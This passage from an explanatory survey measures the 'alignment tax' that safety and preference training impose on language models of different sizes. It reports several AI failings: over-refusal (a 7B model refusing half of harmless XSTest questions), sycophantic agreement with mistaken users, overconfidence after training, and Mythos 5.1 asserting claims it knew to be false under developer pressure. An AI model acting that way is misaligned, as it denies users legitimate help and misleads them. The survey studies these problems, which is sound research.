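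- The 0.6B Qwen model still lost 5.8 points when it wrote its own training text and learned from a copy of itself, which removes nearly all of the mismatch.

The mismatch may itself result from limited ability. *Explain in Your Own Words* proposes that it arises because matching a teacher's entire output can overwhelm a student with limited capacity. Kim and colleagues likewise say the improbable tokens exceed what a small network can represent.

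*Beyond Imitation* (2026) measures the mismatch directly by showing a student the first part of a correct solution and counting how often the student can finish it. If unfamiliar text causes the tax, safety examples that a student can rarely continue should do more damage than examples it can usually continue, even when the same teacher wrote both. Nobody seems to have run that experiment on safety data.

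### Does the student end up less safe?

A distilled student can also appear to have no alignment tax because it has learned little safety. After imitating the external teacher, the 8B Qwen model scored 0.2 points higher than before on Fu and colleagues' full set of reasoning and programming tests. But its rate of harmful answers also rose, from 27% to 34%, even though its training text was meant to teach safety.

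The five models, all finished and already distilled from larger ones, were not very safe to begin with. On the same tests, the Qwen3 models gave harmful answers 66% of the time at 0.6B, 49% at 1.7B and 27% at 8B, and the R1-Distill models did so 73% of the time at 1.5B and 55% at 8B. The alignment tests in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* cover instruction following, writing and human preferences, but not whether a model refuses harmful requests, so the report has no matching safety figure for its capability gains.

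*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) provides different evidence that the type of distillation matters. It compares DeepSeek's and Cogito's distilled versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. DeepSeek's versions imitated R1's text, while the researchers say Cogito's used on-policy correction. The test measured adversarial robustness, which is how well a model classifies sentences reworded to mislead it. Cogito's method raised Qwen's robustness, while DeepSeek's sharply lowered it. Both methods lowered Llama's robustness, Cogito's moderately and DeepSeek's from 56.9 to 2.6, the largest drop in the comparison.

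Deniz and colleagues argue that imitating fixed text makes a student overconfident in the teacher's exact wording, so small changes to a prompt cause it to make mistakes. They also compared the models' internal states on 50 misleading prompts. After DeepSeek's distillation, the states were almost unrelated to the base model's, with average cosine similarities of 0.09 for Llama and 0.07 for Qwen. After Cogito's, the averages were 0.83 and 0.53.

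However, a score of 2.6 is suspiciously low. The model only has to choose between a few labels, such as positive and negative, so guessing should score at least 30. A model that scores far below that has probably stopped answering in the expected form, perhaps because it writes long reasoning instead of a label. DeepSeek's training changed the models' internal states a great deal, but that is as consistent with a change in answer format as with a loss of robustness. The tests don't include harmful requests, so they can't show that either method weakened refusals.

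A developer could test whether distillation lowers the tax or only hides it by using two teachers that are identical except for alignment data, the same pair that would isolate the tax in ordinary post-training. The developer would distill each teacher into students of several sizes, using identical prompts, and measure the students' capability and refusals. If the aligned teacher's students refused harmful requests as reliably as their teacher and scored as well on capability as the other teacher's students, distillation would have passed on alignment without a tax.

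## Safety training in small and on-device models

A model that runs on a phone or laptop has to fit in the device's memory. At four bits per parameter, a 3B model takes up about 1.5 gigabytes, an 8B model about 4 and a 32B model about 16, so most on-device models have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues reported severe alignment taxes in this size range. Later experiments found that safety training lowered such models' scores on reasoning tests by anywhere from almost nothing to two thirds. The training data and method seem to explain more of that variation than model size does.

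### Reward and losses in a 3B model

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tracks the alignment tax during the training of OpenLLaMA-3B, an open 3-billion-parameter model. The researchers first tuned the model on conversations and then ran ten rounds of preference training. In each round, OpenLLaMA-3B wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a preference model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the researchers trained OpenLLaMA-3B on those answers.

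As the preference scores rose, reading comprehension and translation kept getting worse. Common-sense scores rose at first and then fell, so a developer who stopped early and tested only common sense would have reported a gain. The researchers measured all declines relative to the instruction-tuned model, so their results leave out any damage from the instruction tuning itself.

Most of the remedies they tried reduced the tax but also lowered the preference score. The best trade-off generally came from averaging the weights of the model before RLHF, $\theta_0$, with those of the model after it, $\theta$:

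$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

The developer chooses the averaging weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, after training. Lin and colleagues also tried the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT, which mixes pretraining text into the alignment data. They used up to four times as much pretraining text as alignment data, but this beat averaging only on reading comprehension. A refined version of averaging, with a separate $\alpha$ for the early, middle and late layers, raised the reading score of Zephyr-7B, a finished assistant, from 37.5 to 38.9 and its win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%. These gains are small, but averaging adds no parameters, so at least part of the alignment tax at 3B and 7B was avoidable.

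### The same refusals at 7 and 32 billion parameters

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied it to s1.1-32B, a Qwen2.5 model with extra training in reasoning. Their dataset, DirectRefusal, pairs 1,000 harmful questions with a fixed short thought and a refusal. The share of harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average reasoning accuracy also fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, an alignment tax of 30.9 points.

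*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the same dataset on s1.1-7B, and average accuracy fell from 57.8% to 18.5%.

It is tempting to read the gap of 8 points as the effect of size. The training does match closely, since both groups updated every weight, for five passes through the data, at the same learning rate. But the two averages have only two tests in common. Xie and colleagues also trained the 32B model themselves, which allows a better comparison:

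| Tax, in points | s1.1-7B | s1.1-32B | s1.1-32B in the earlier study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 14.1 | 24.7 | 23.2 |
| MATH500 | 71.2 | 18.2 | 42.8 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 54.4 | 36.0 | – |
| MMLU-Pro | 17.2 | – | – |
| AIME 2024 | – | 6.7 | 26.7 |
| Average | 39.2 | 21.4 | 30.9 |

On MATH500, the same 32B model trained with the same refusal data lost 18 points in one study and 43 in the other. This 25-point difference is three times the gap between the two headline figures. Xie and colleagues used another language model to grade the answers, which may have accepted some correct ones in an unusual format. They also cut answers off at 5,000 tokens, which probably explains why their 32B model started with a lower AIME score (26.7% against 40%), so its score could not fall as far.

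On the three tests that Xie and colleagues gave to both models, the average tax was 46.6 points at 7B and 26.3 at 32B, so the larger model lost less with this dataset. Both models ended up answering safely at least 97% of the time. The 7B model had the smaller tax on GPQA, but only because its score fell to 25.8%, about what guessing would give, and could hardly fall further.

### Rewriting the refusals in the model's own style

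Xie and colleagues suspected that the refusals' unfamiliar style caused the drop in scores. They had the model rewrite each thought and refusal from the dataset in its own words, keeping the original if a rewrite was too long or commented on the rewriting task. After training on the rewritten data, the 7B model averaged 48.7%, recovering 30 of the 39 lost points.

Rewriting also removed nearly all of the larger model's advantage on the three shared tests:

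| Refusal data | Tax at 7B | Tax at 32B | Safe answers at 7B | Safe answers at 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.6 | 26.3 | 99.5% | 97.0% |
| Rewritten | 9.2 | 8.8 | 96.3% | 93.9% |

The 32B model seems to have been better at withstanding unsuitable data rather than at learning to refuse. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that a large effect of size found with one dataset may not appear with another.

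Repetitive reasoning may be a bigger problem than unfamiliar wording, however. Every example in DirectRefusal contains the same short thought, and a model that learns to think briefly about everything will do badly at long mathematics problems. Rewriting replaced that thought with many different ones. Two other safety datasets help separate the explanations. The 7B model lost 17 points when trained on STAR-1, which has reasoning written for each request, and rewriting recovered only 3 of them. It lost 37 points when trained on R1-ACT, which puts all its reasoning into one three-step structure, and rewriting recovered 21. Rewriting therefore helped most where the original text was most repetitive. This would fit Fu and colleagues' finding that the authorship of the training text accounted for little of the tax.

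The number of examples also matters. Ten examples from DirectRefusal raised the 7B model's average safety score from 38% to 89%, and the full thousand raised it to 99.5%. The last few points of safety came with by far the largest loss of accuracy, as the model's MATH500 score fell from an initial 81.4% to 56.6% after 100 examples and 16.4% after 600.

Part of this loss probably reflects how the model sets out its answers rather than how well it reasons. Under the same conditions, the ordinary Qwen2.5 7B assistant scored 19.2% on MATH500, while s1.1-7B, which differs from it only by training on a small set of worked solutions, scored 81.4%. A dataset that small is unlikely to have taught the model that much mathematics, so part of the gain probably also came from how it sets out its answers.

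### Smaller updates to the weights

Ordinary training can also change far more of a network than refusal requires. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested a method that restricts the change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains only a correction built from two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

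$B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ here is a fixed scaling factor. If $r$ is 1 and $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, training adjusts 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Every weight in $W$ can still change, but only as part of a single pattern.

Training three reasoning models, of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the DirectRefusal dataset made each one safer but worse at reasoning when all the weights were updated. LoRA with $r = 1$ made them about as safe and kept their reasoning close to its original level, with slight losses in some areas, such as the 14B model's programming. In most layers of the 14B model, full training spread its changes over the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions, although earlier research had found that refusal depends on only one or a few.

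This is good news for small reasoning models, but it may not apply to ordinary assistants. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman started from an instruction-tuned model without reasoning training, LoRA no longer avoided the trade-off. In their theoretical model, the damage from choosing too large an $r$ is roughly

$$\text{damage} \propto \frac{\text{surplus rank}}{\text{dimension of the ability to preserve}}$$

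By this account, reasoning tolerates the extra changes because, unlike simple instruction following, it depends on many directions. Many on-device models are ordinary assistants rather than reasoning models, because long reasoning is slow on a phone.

### One task survives and another collapses

A small update can still do a lot of damage. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, used LoRA to train just 0.034% of the parameters of Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and tested it on three tasks involving company filings. These are average accuracies over eight training runs:

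| Task | Before | After | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the company, section and date from a passage | 97.50 | 96.95 | 0.55 |
| Write a command that calls the right software tool | 98.75 | 95.23 | 3.52 |
| Sort a question into one of five categories | 93.75 | 63.59 | 30.16 |

The average of the three taxes is 11 points, which describes none of them.

The training was a form of DPO on 549 pairs of answers, with an added term that kept the preferred answers likely. In about 70% of the pairs, the preferred answer was a long analysis and the rejected one was a shortened version without the figures. Yuan observes that sorting suffered most and that its output, a bare category label, is the least like a long analysis, but does not claim that this difference caused the decline. None of the pairs covered sorting or extraction, which also needs a terse answer.

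Another possible explanation is that the damaged skills were the newest. The model had learned sorting and tool commands from 862 examples just before the preference training, which kept adjusting the same small set of added weights. None of those examples used the extraction format, so that skill presumably came from the original Qwen model, whose weights stayed frozen. If so, the tax on each skill depended on which weights stored it.

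The scoring method also made a big difference. Partway through training, extraction accuracy was 61.6% on an exact-match test, but 98.8% when "1" was accepted as equivalent to "Item 1". The loss in sorting was real by comparison. At the end of training, the model chose a wrong category 26% of the time and made up a category 11% of the time.

Yuan's experiment shows that preference training can affect a small model's abilities very unevenly. It can't show how the tax from safety training changes with scale, because it covered only one model size and included no harmful requests.

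### Reasoning about safety only when necessary

Some developers teach a model to reason about whether a request is safe before it answers. This protects better than a learned refusal against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. But it makes every reply longer, which is a serious cost on a phone. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EASE*, tried to get the protection without the delay, in three stages:

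1. A 14B reasoning model writes out safety reasoning for about 10,000 harmful prompts, and the small model learns to imitate it.
2. The researchers test the original small model on another 10,000 jailbreak prompts to find the kinds that get past it.
3. They train the small model again, with safety reasoning on 1,500 prompts of those kinds and direct answers to 2,750 ordinary or plainly harmful requests.

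The EASE paper compares its method with training on refusals alone and with training the model to reason about every request. The tax below is an average over MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K, and the attack figures are the share of prompts in one jailbreak test, WildJailbreak, that produced a harmful answer.

| Model | Tax, refusals | Always reasoning | EASE | Successful attacks before | Refusals | Always reasoning | EASE |
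|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 42.8% | 23.3% | 11.7% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 46.7% | 18.5% | 11.2% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 32.5% | 12.7% | 11.1% | 3.4% |

EASE had the lowest tax and the fewest successful attacks in all three models. The tax from refusal training was about twice as large for the 3B Qwen model as for the 1.5B one, the reverse of the expected trend, although the 3B model's vulnerability also fell further.

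The alignment tax was much larger in computation than in accuracy. On HellaSwag, the 1.5B model's answers averaged 29 tokens before safety training, 317 when it reasoned about every request, and 31 with EASE. Measured as Leike does, by the extra compute needed to use the model, the tax on this test is roughly 1,000% for reasoning about every request and about 7% for EASE. On a device that writes 20 tokens a second, reasoning about every request would lengthen the wait from 1.5 seconds to 16, while EASE would barely change it. With EASE, the model still averaged 367 tokens in reply to the jailbreak prompts, but most users rarely send any.

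All three models had already been through their makers' own alignment, so the table gives only the price of additional safety.

### When a low tax means little safety

In one run, Xie and colleagues trained the 7B model on the original refusals with a compressed form of LoRA. Its average reasoning score rose from 57.8% to 58.0%, so there was no alignment tax. But the model still answered safely only 38.3% of the time, and five of its eight test scores changed by less than a tenth of a point. The same method with the rewritten refusals produced 98.7% safe answers and a reasoning score of 59.2%, which is much better evidence that the training has a low alignment tax.

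The choice of training data can similarly make the alignment tax look small. Huang and colleagues also trained the 32B model on SafeChain, a dataset with long reasoning about each request. The tax was 7.1 points, compared with 30.9 after training on DirectRefusal, but the model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the test questions, compared with 0.8% after DirectRefusal.

A model can also score well on safety by refusing too much. The 7B model that answered safely 99.5% of the time also refused half of the harmless questions in XSTest, which only sound dangerous. It had refused none of them before. Tests made up only of harmful requests can't detect this, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Badly damaged models may also reply with incoherent text that an automatic judge can't classify reliably.

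Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, measured all three quantities in several sizes of Qwen3. These are their results for training on DirectRefusal with LoRA, with harmful answers averaged over three tests:

| Model | Tax on reasoning | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 4.3 | 63% to 31% | 5% to 84% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.9 | 47% to 27% | 1% to 62% |
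| Qwen3 4B | 0.2 | 30% to 24% | 1% to 32% |

The tax column is weaker support for the scale hypothesis than it appears to be on its own, because the training cut the 4B model's harmful answers by only 6 points, compared with 32 for the 0.6B model. The 4B model lost only 0.2 points on reasoning, but it gained almost no safety and refused a third of harmless questions, so the training was not worthwhile at that size.

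Better training narrows the gap. When Lee and colleagues trained each model on refusals it had written itself, the tax was 1.0 point at 0.6B and 0.5 at 1.7B, and both models refused fewer than 7% of the harmless questions. The 0.6B model still gave more harmful answers (37% against 23%), so its tax would probably have been higher if it had been made equally safe. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports similarly small losses in larger Qwen3 models. At 8B, two versions of its method cut a harmfulness score from 42 to about 12 and lowered reasoning scores by 0.5 and 1.4 points. At 14B, they cut the harmfulness score from 38 to about 8 and lowered reasoning scores by 0.3 and 0.4 points. Larger models do seem to have an advantage here, but only of about a point.

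*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open models with 3 to 235 billion parameters and found no general relation between size and safety. Larger Gemma models were safer, while larger models in the GPT-OSS, Qwen and Llama families were less safe. Each score reflects a model's worst result under several kinds of attack, so a ranking based on everyday requests could differ. The makers' safety training also differed, and Deniz and colleagues still think that complex safety behavior requires some minimum size. Results for models that process images were also mixed. In *MME-Safety* (2026), Qwen3-VL gave fewer harmful answers as it got larger, while InternVL-2.5-MPO got worse at its largest size.

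The scores that makers publish may understate the alignment tax on small models. In Alibaba's scores, only the smallest Qwen3 model lost accuracy on English exam questions answered directly. In tests by Lee and colleagues, that model was also about twice as likely as the 4B model to give a harmful answer. Making it as safe as the 4B model would take more training and probably raise the tax.

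## Losses that remain in the largest models

A large model can keep its exam scores through alignment training and still become overconfident and write more predictably. The loss of variety in fiction shrinks a great deal with size in one model family and much less in others. Overconfidence persists at every size that researchers have compared before and after training. A few losses grow with size, as InstructGPT's did on reading tests at 175 billion parameters. Even the 80B Qwen model in CapTrack lost much of its performance in other languages. Agreement with mistaken users can rise or fall with size depending on the test, and it is better described as a failure of alignment than as lost ability.

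### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) was an early sign that a very large model could keep its average accuracy through RLHF. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after.

Scores on individual exams changed much more. The SAT writing score fell from 90.9% to 84.1%, while the score on a US chemistry olympiad exam rose from 51.7% to 63.3%. These percentages are consistent with exams of 44 and 60 questions, which would make the changes three and seven questions. Such small changes are weak evidence that RLHF damaged or improved any particular skill.

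OpenAI left free-response questions out of the comparison because its way of sampling answers probably favored the model that could follow instructions. The near-zero tax was therefore measured only on multiple-choice questions. The largest InstructGPT model had lost the most on tests where it had to write the answer itself.

Calibration, however, got much worse with RLHF. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts a model's answers into groups by the probability the model gave them, then compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

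$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 of its answers a probability of 90% and gets 45 of them right, and it gives the other 50 a probability of 60% and gets 30 right. Confidence matches accuracy in both groups, so the error is zero. After alignment training, the model still gets 75 answers right but gives every answer a probability of 95%, which raises the error to 0.20.

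The tax on accuracy in this example is zero, but after the training all the answers look equally certain. The user can no longer pick out the 50 doubtful answers to check and spend less time on the rest.

GPT-4 was still better calibrated than GPT-3.5. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared the two on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its answer a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at similar confidence. The study suggests that calibration may improve with scale, but the two models differed in more than size. The study also has no scores from before RLHF, so it can't show how much calibration either model lost.

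### Confidence stays high in larger models

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) measured the loss in seven open models by comparing each base model with its released version. The table gives their results on MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten answer options.

| Model | Tax on accuracy, in points | ECE before | ECE after | Average confidence after (estimate) |
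|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | −3.0 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 80% |
| Gemma 3 4B | −1.9 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 94% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.6 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 93% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.6 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.7 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 88% |

Every model became much less well calibrated. The damage seems to shrink with size in Gemma, where calibration error rose by 0.62 at 4B and by 0.44 at 27B. In Qwen2.5, the smallest model had the smallest increase.

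Among the aligned Gemma models, calibration error fell with size because the larger models were right more often, not because they were less confident. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding the accuracy to the error gives the confidence estimates in the last column. By these estimates, the 27B Gemma model was about as confident as the 4B one, but it got 18 more questions right out of every hundred. In the aligned Qwen2.5 models, estimated confidence rose steadily with size.

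The accuracy results are also evidence against the scale hypothesis. Alignment raised accuracy in the two smaller Gemma models and lowered it in the two larger ones, although the 1B base model scored only 11.2%, little better than guessing, so its accuracy could hardly have fallen.

Some of the lost accuracy and calibration is easy to recover. Hu and colleagues averaged the weights of each base model with those of its released version, much as Lin and colleagues had done with models from before and after RLHF. The averaged models were often more accurate than either original. The best mixture beat the released version by more than four points at 12B and 27B, but only slightly at smaller sizes.

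However, the averaging also undid much of the alignment. These are results for the 12B Gemma model, where the last column is a safety score for toxic writing and higher is better:

| Share of released weights | MMLU-Pro | ECE | Following instructions | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base model) | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
| 50% | 44.1 | 0.27 | 47.5 | 43.3 |
| 90% | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 58.2 |
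| 100% (released model) | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 86.4 |

The half-and-half model halved the calibration error, but it was no safer than the base model on this test. Even the model with 90% of the released weights lost about two thirds of the safety gain, but it kept nearly all of the ability to follow instructions. Hu and colleagues call mixtures like these sweet spots, but that description is fair only for users who don't need the safety training.

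An easier fix is temperature scaling, in which the developer divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. This lowers the model's confidence without changing its answers. In the earlier example, it could turn every 95% into 75%, which would reduce the calibration error to zero. Low calibration error is necessary for trusting a model's confidence, but it isn't sufficient, because the user still wouldn't know which answers to check.

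Overconfidence also undermines a common method for getting better answers, asking a model the same question several times and taking the most frequent answer. As Hu and colleagues point out, a model that is nearly certain of a wrong answer will repeat it.

The largest of these models has 27 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-4 probably had. Evidence from current frontier models is thinner and of a different kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model declined to answer factual questions less often than its predecessor, and so gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a November review of the next version, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model is "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" when it helps experts with biology research. It overestimated the novelty of a minor variation on existing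 work. Neither source gives a base model's results for comparison, so the problems could come from pretraining as easily as from alignment.

### How predictable a model's fiction becomes

A loss of variety is harder to score than a wrong answer, because no reference answer exists. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, used the models themselves as the measuring instrument. A model reads a short story up to some point and writes its own continuation, exactly as long as the author's next sentence. The same model then gives a probability to every token in both versions. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely words count as more surprising. Sui divided the surprise of the author's sentence by that of the model's own:

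$$G = \frac{\text{average surprise of the author's tokens}}{\text{average surprise of the model's tokens}}$$

The alignment tax is the tuned model's ratio minus its base model's ratio. Suppose the author's words typically have a probability of 5%, which is a surprise of 3.0, and the base model's own words have a probability of 25%, which is a surprise of about 1.4. Dividing the first surprise by the second gives a ratio of 2.2. If tuning raises the typical probability of the model's own words to 37% and leaves the author's words at 5%, the surprise of the model's own words falls to 1.0 and the ratio rises to 3.0, so the tax is 0.8.

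Sui tested 28 models on stories that *The New Yorker* published between 2010 and 2019. Base models of every size had a ratio of about 2.2, so size alone did little to make their writing less predictable. Tuning usually widened the gap.

The table also shows the tax on two other measures. "Reliance on context" compares how much the story so far raises the probability of the author's words with how much it raises the probability of the model's words. A model that always writes the obvious next thing relies heavily on context. The last column combines ordinary surprise with reliance on context at the points where the model's predictions are least certain.

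| Model | Ratio, base | Ratio, tuned | Tax on the ratio | Tax on reliance on context | Tax at uncertain points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.18 | 3.01 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 2.19 | 2.48 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 2.15 | 2.32 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.10 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 2.15 | 2.99 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.21 | 3.90 | 1.69 | −0.11 | 0.48 |
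| Gemma 3 12B | 2.15 | 3.29 | 1.14 | −0.04 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.33 | 3.60 | 1.27 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.17 | 2.13 | −0.04 | 0.11 | −0.17 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.12 | 2.07 | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

OLMo 2 provides some of the best support for the scale hypothesis, because its tax shrinks with size on all three measures and almost disappears at 32B. In OLMo 3, the next generation from the same developer, the tax on the ratio falls only from 1.10 to 0.84. The tax on the new 32B model is about the same as on the old 7B one, so a change in recipe cancelled the benefit of more than four times as many parameters.

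On the *New Yorker* stories, Gemma 3's tax on the ratio rises again between 12B and 27B, although Sui writes that it falls steadily in this family too. The Llama and Mistral models had essentially no tax on this measure. The tax varies more among models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, from slightly below zero to 1.10, than between the smallest and largest models of any family in the table.

OLMo 3 allows a more direct comparison because its developer also trained a reasoning version of each size from the same base models. The tax on the ratio rose slightly with size for the reasoning models, from 0.54 at 7B to 0.63 at 32B, although it fell with size under the other kind of post-training.

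The choice of measure matters just as much. Sui treats the ratio as descriptive, because a model naturally finds its own text predictable, and uses the two measures in the right-hand columns as the main evidence. Those two measures disagree in OLMo 3, where the tax on reliance on context nearly disappears at 32B while the tax at uncertain points grows from 0.06 to 0.52. They also disagree in Gemma 3, but in the opposite direction.

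It is also unclear how much readers lose. When Sui scored passages with a model trained on expert judgements of writing, more surprising text tended to score higher, but the correlations were only about 0.1. Surprise can come from a good plot twist or from incoherence, and in about a third of the model and dataset combinations, quality peaked at a high but not extreme level of surprise. The ratio was about the same for essays and news as for fiction, though models relied on context more heavily in stories.

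Varied outputs don't always vary in the way people's answers do. Hu and colleagues also tested how well a model could predict the range of answers that groups of people give in surveys and experiments. The base model scored 7.7 and the released model 18.2, so tuning helped considerably, but a mixture of the two did best, at 20.4.

Increasing a model's size can reduce the loss of variety, but not reliably. A developer that wants varied writing from a large model has to check for it after each change in post-training.

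### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. In an early study of how it changes with model size, Perez and colleagues (2022) used language models to write the test questions. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), they found that larger models more often repeated the answer the user seemed to prefer. This suggested that scale could make an alignment problem worse.

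Later measurements don't show one trend:

| Study | What it measured | In larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | Repeating the user's preferred answer | more sycophancy |
| *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* | Changing an answer after the user gives an opinion | right answers hold better, wrong ones rarely correct themselves |
| *SyPS* | Sensitivity to social cues in the prompt | no steady change |
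| *SycoPhantasy* | Scoring pictures of fantasy characters | much less sycophancy |

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested models on questions asked alone, with a correct opinion from the user, and with an incorrect one. Every model did best with a correct opinion and worst with an incorrect one. Larger models more often kept a right answer under pressure, but they changed a wrong answer mainly when the user supplied the right one. They also tended to become more confident even when they abandoned a right answer, showing both sycophancy and the overconfidence described above.

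In *SyPS* (2026), the largest model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, was the least sensitive to social cues, but models between 7 and 14 billion parameters differed widely. The steepest decline in sycophancy with size is in *SycoPhantasy* (2026), which reports a correlation of −0.96 between sycophancy and the logarithm of model size. Its models were all small and open, and the correlation and its p-value imply that there were only six. The models scored pictures, which is a different task from disagreeing with a person.

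Problem difficulty can reverse which of two models is more easily misled by wrong hints. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) attached wrong hints to 100 hard mathematics problems. GPT-5.1 adopted the hinted answer in 8 cases and the much weaker GPT-3.5 in none. On easier problems, GPT-3.5 followed wrong hints 24% to 32% of the time. The proposed explanation is that a model needs some skill to build a plausible argument for a wrong answer, and GPT-3.5 lacked that skill on the hard problems. GPT-5.1 was still more accurate on the hard problems, at 76% against 43%.

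Sycophancy may not be a single behavior. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three proposed kinds across 948 situations involving social pressure. The written answers were so similar that a classifier given only the text labeled just 57.8% of them correctly, but the three kinds were perfectly separable inside the network from the fourteenth layer onward. If different tests trigger different kinds, there is no reason to expect their results to follow the same trend with model size.

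Whether sycophancy counts as an alignment tax depends on how the model performs when the user gives no opinion. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly when they are asked neutrally, but only 60 when the user suggests a wrong answer. The model can still answer the other 20, and a test that used only neutral questions would show no loss. The drop is a failure to be honest under pressure, so the training has produced less alignment rather than reduced capability in exchange for alignment.

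Preference training can still cause sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that sycophancy increased with the number of preference pairs used in training, though about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs, less than 30% of the data, produced as much as the full dataset. The study concludes that sycophancy is a feature of preference training itself and can't easily be filtered out of the data. If so, a trend in sycophancy with model size could partly reflect how much preference data a developer used on each model.

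The problem persists in very capable models. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When it judged the harm to be low, the model more often followed a developer's instructions to assert claims it knew to be false. Anthropic's wording implies that the model had the relevant knowledge, so this too is an alignment failure.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

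Comparing Claude Fable 5.2 with Claude Mythos 5.2 seems like a direct way to measure how much safeguards reduce a model's performance. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organizations in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. The two previous versions were released the same way, and each has published scores for Fable and Mythos on the same tests. Terminal-Bench tests whether a model can complete technical tasks through a computer's command line, and OSWorld tests whether it can operate a desktop.

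| Test | Version | Mythos | Fable | Cost of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 5.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 5.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 5 | 88.0 | 84.3 | 3.7 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 5 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 0 |

The scores for version 5.1 are from Anthropic's launch table, as paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, and those for version 5 are from a comparison by R&D World (2026).

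The 5.1-point gap comes from classifiers, separate programs that screen requests for signs of danger. When a classifier flagged a task, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over from Fable. The 66 tasks covered subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs, and paddo notes that none involved cybersecurity. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the gap alone would not be conclusive, but Anthropic attributes it to the tasks on which its earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened.

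In version 5, according to LLM Stats, a safeguard interrupted 20.9% of Fable's Terminal-Bench trials. If the 3.7-point loss came entirely from those trials, the interruptions lowered the score on them by about 18 points on average. That is more than the difference between the models would suggest, since Opus 4.8 scored 82.7 on the whole test, only 5.3 points below Mythos. Taking over a half-finished task may be hard, or the older model may have been especially weak on the flagged tasks.

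An outside test can greatly overstate the alignment tax. In July 2026, Fable 5's score on a set of debugging tasks fell from 86.2 to 25.9 after Anthropic added a new classifier. Saxton (2026) explains in *Judge the whole stack, not the model card* that only 3 of the 12 tasks reached the model and that the testers scored every rerouted task as zero.

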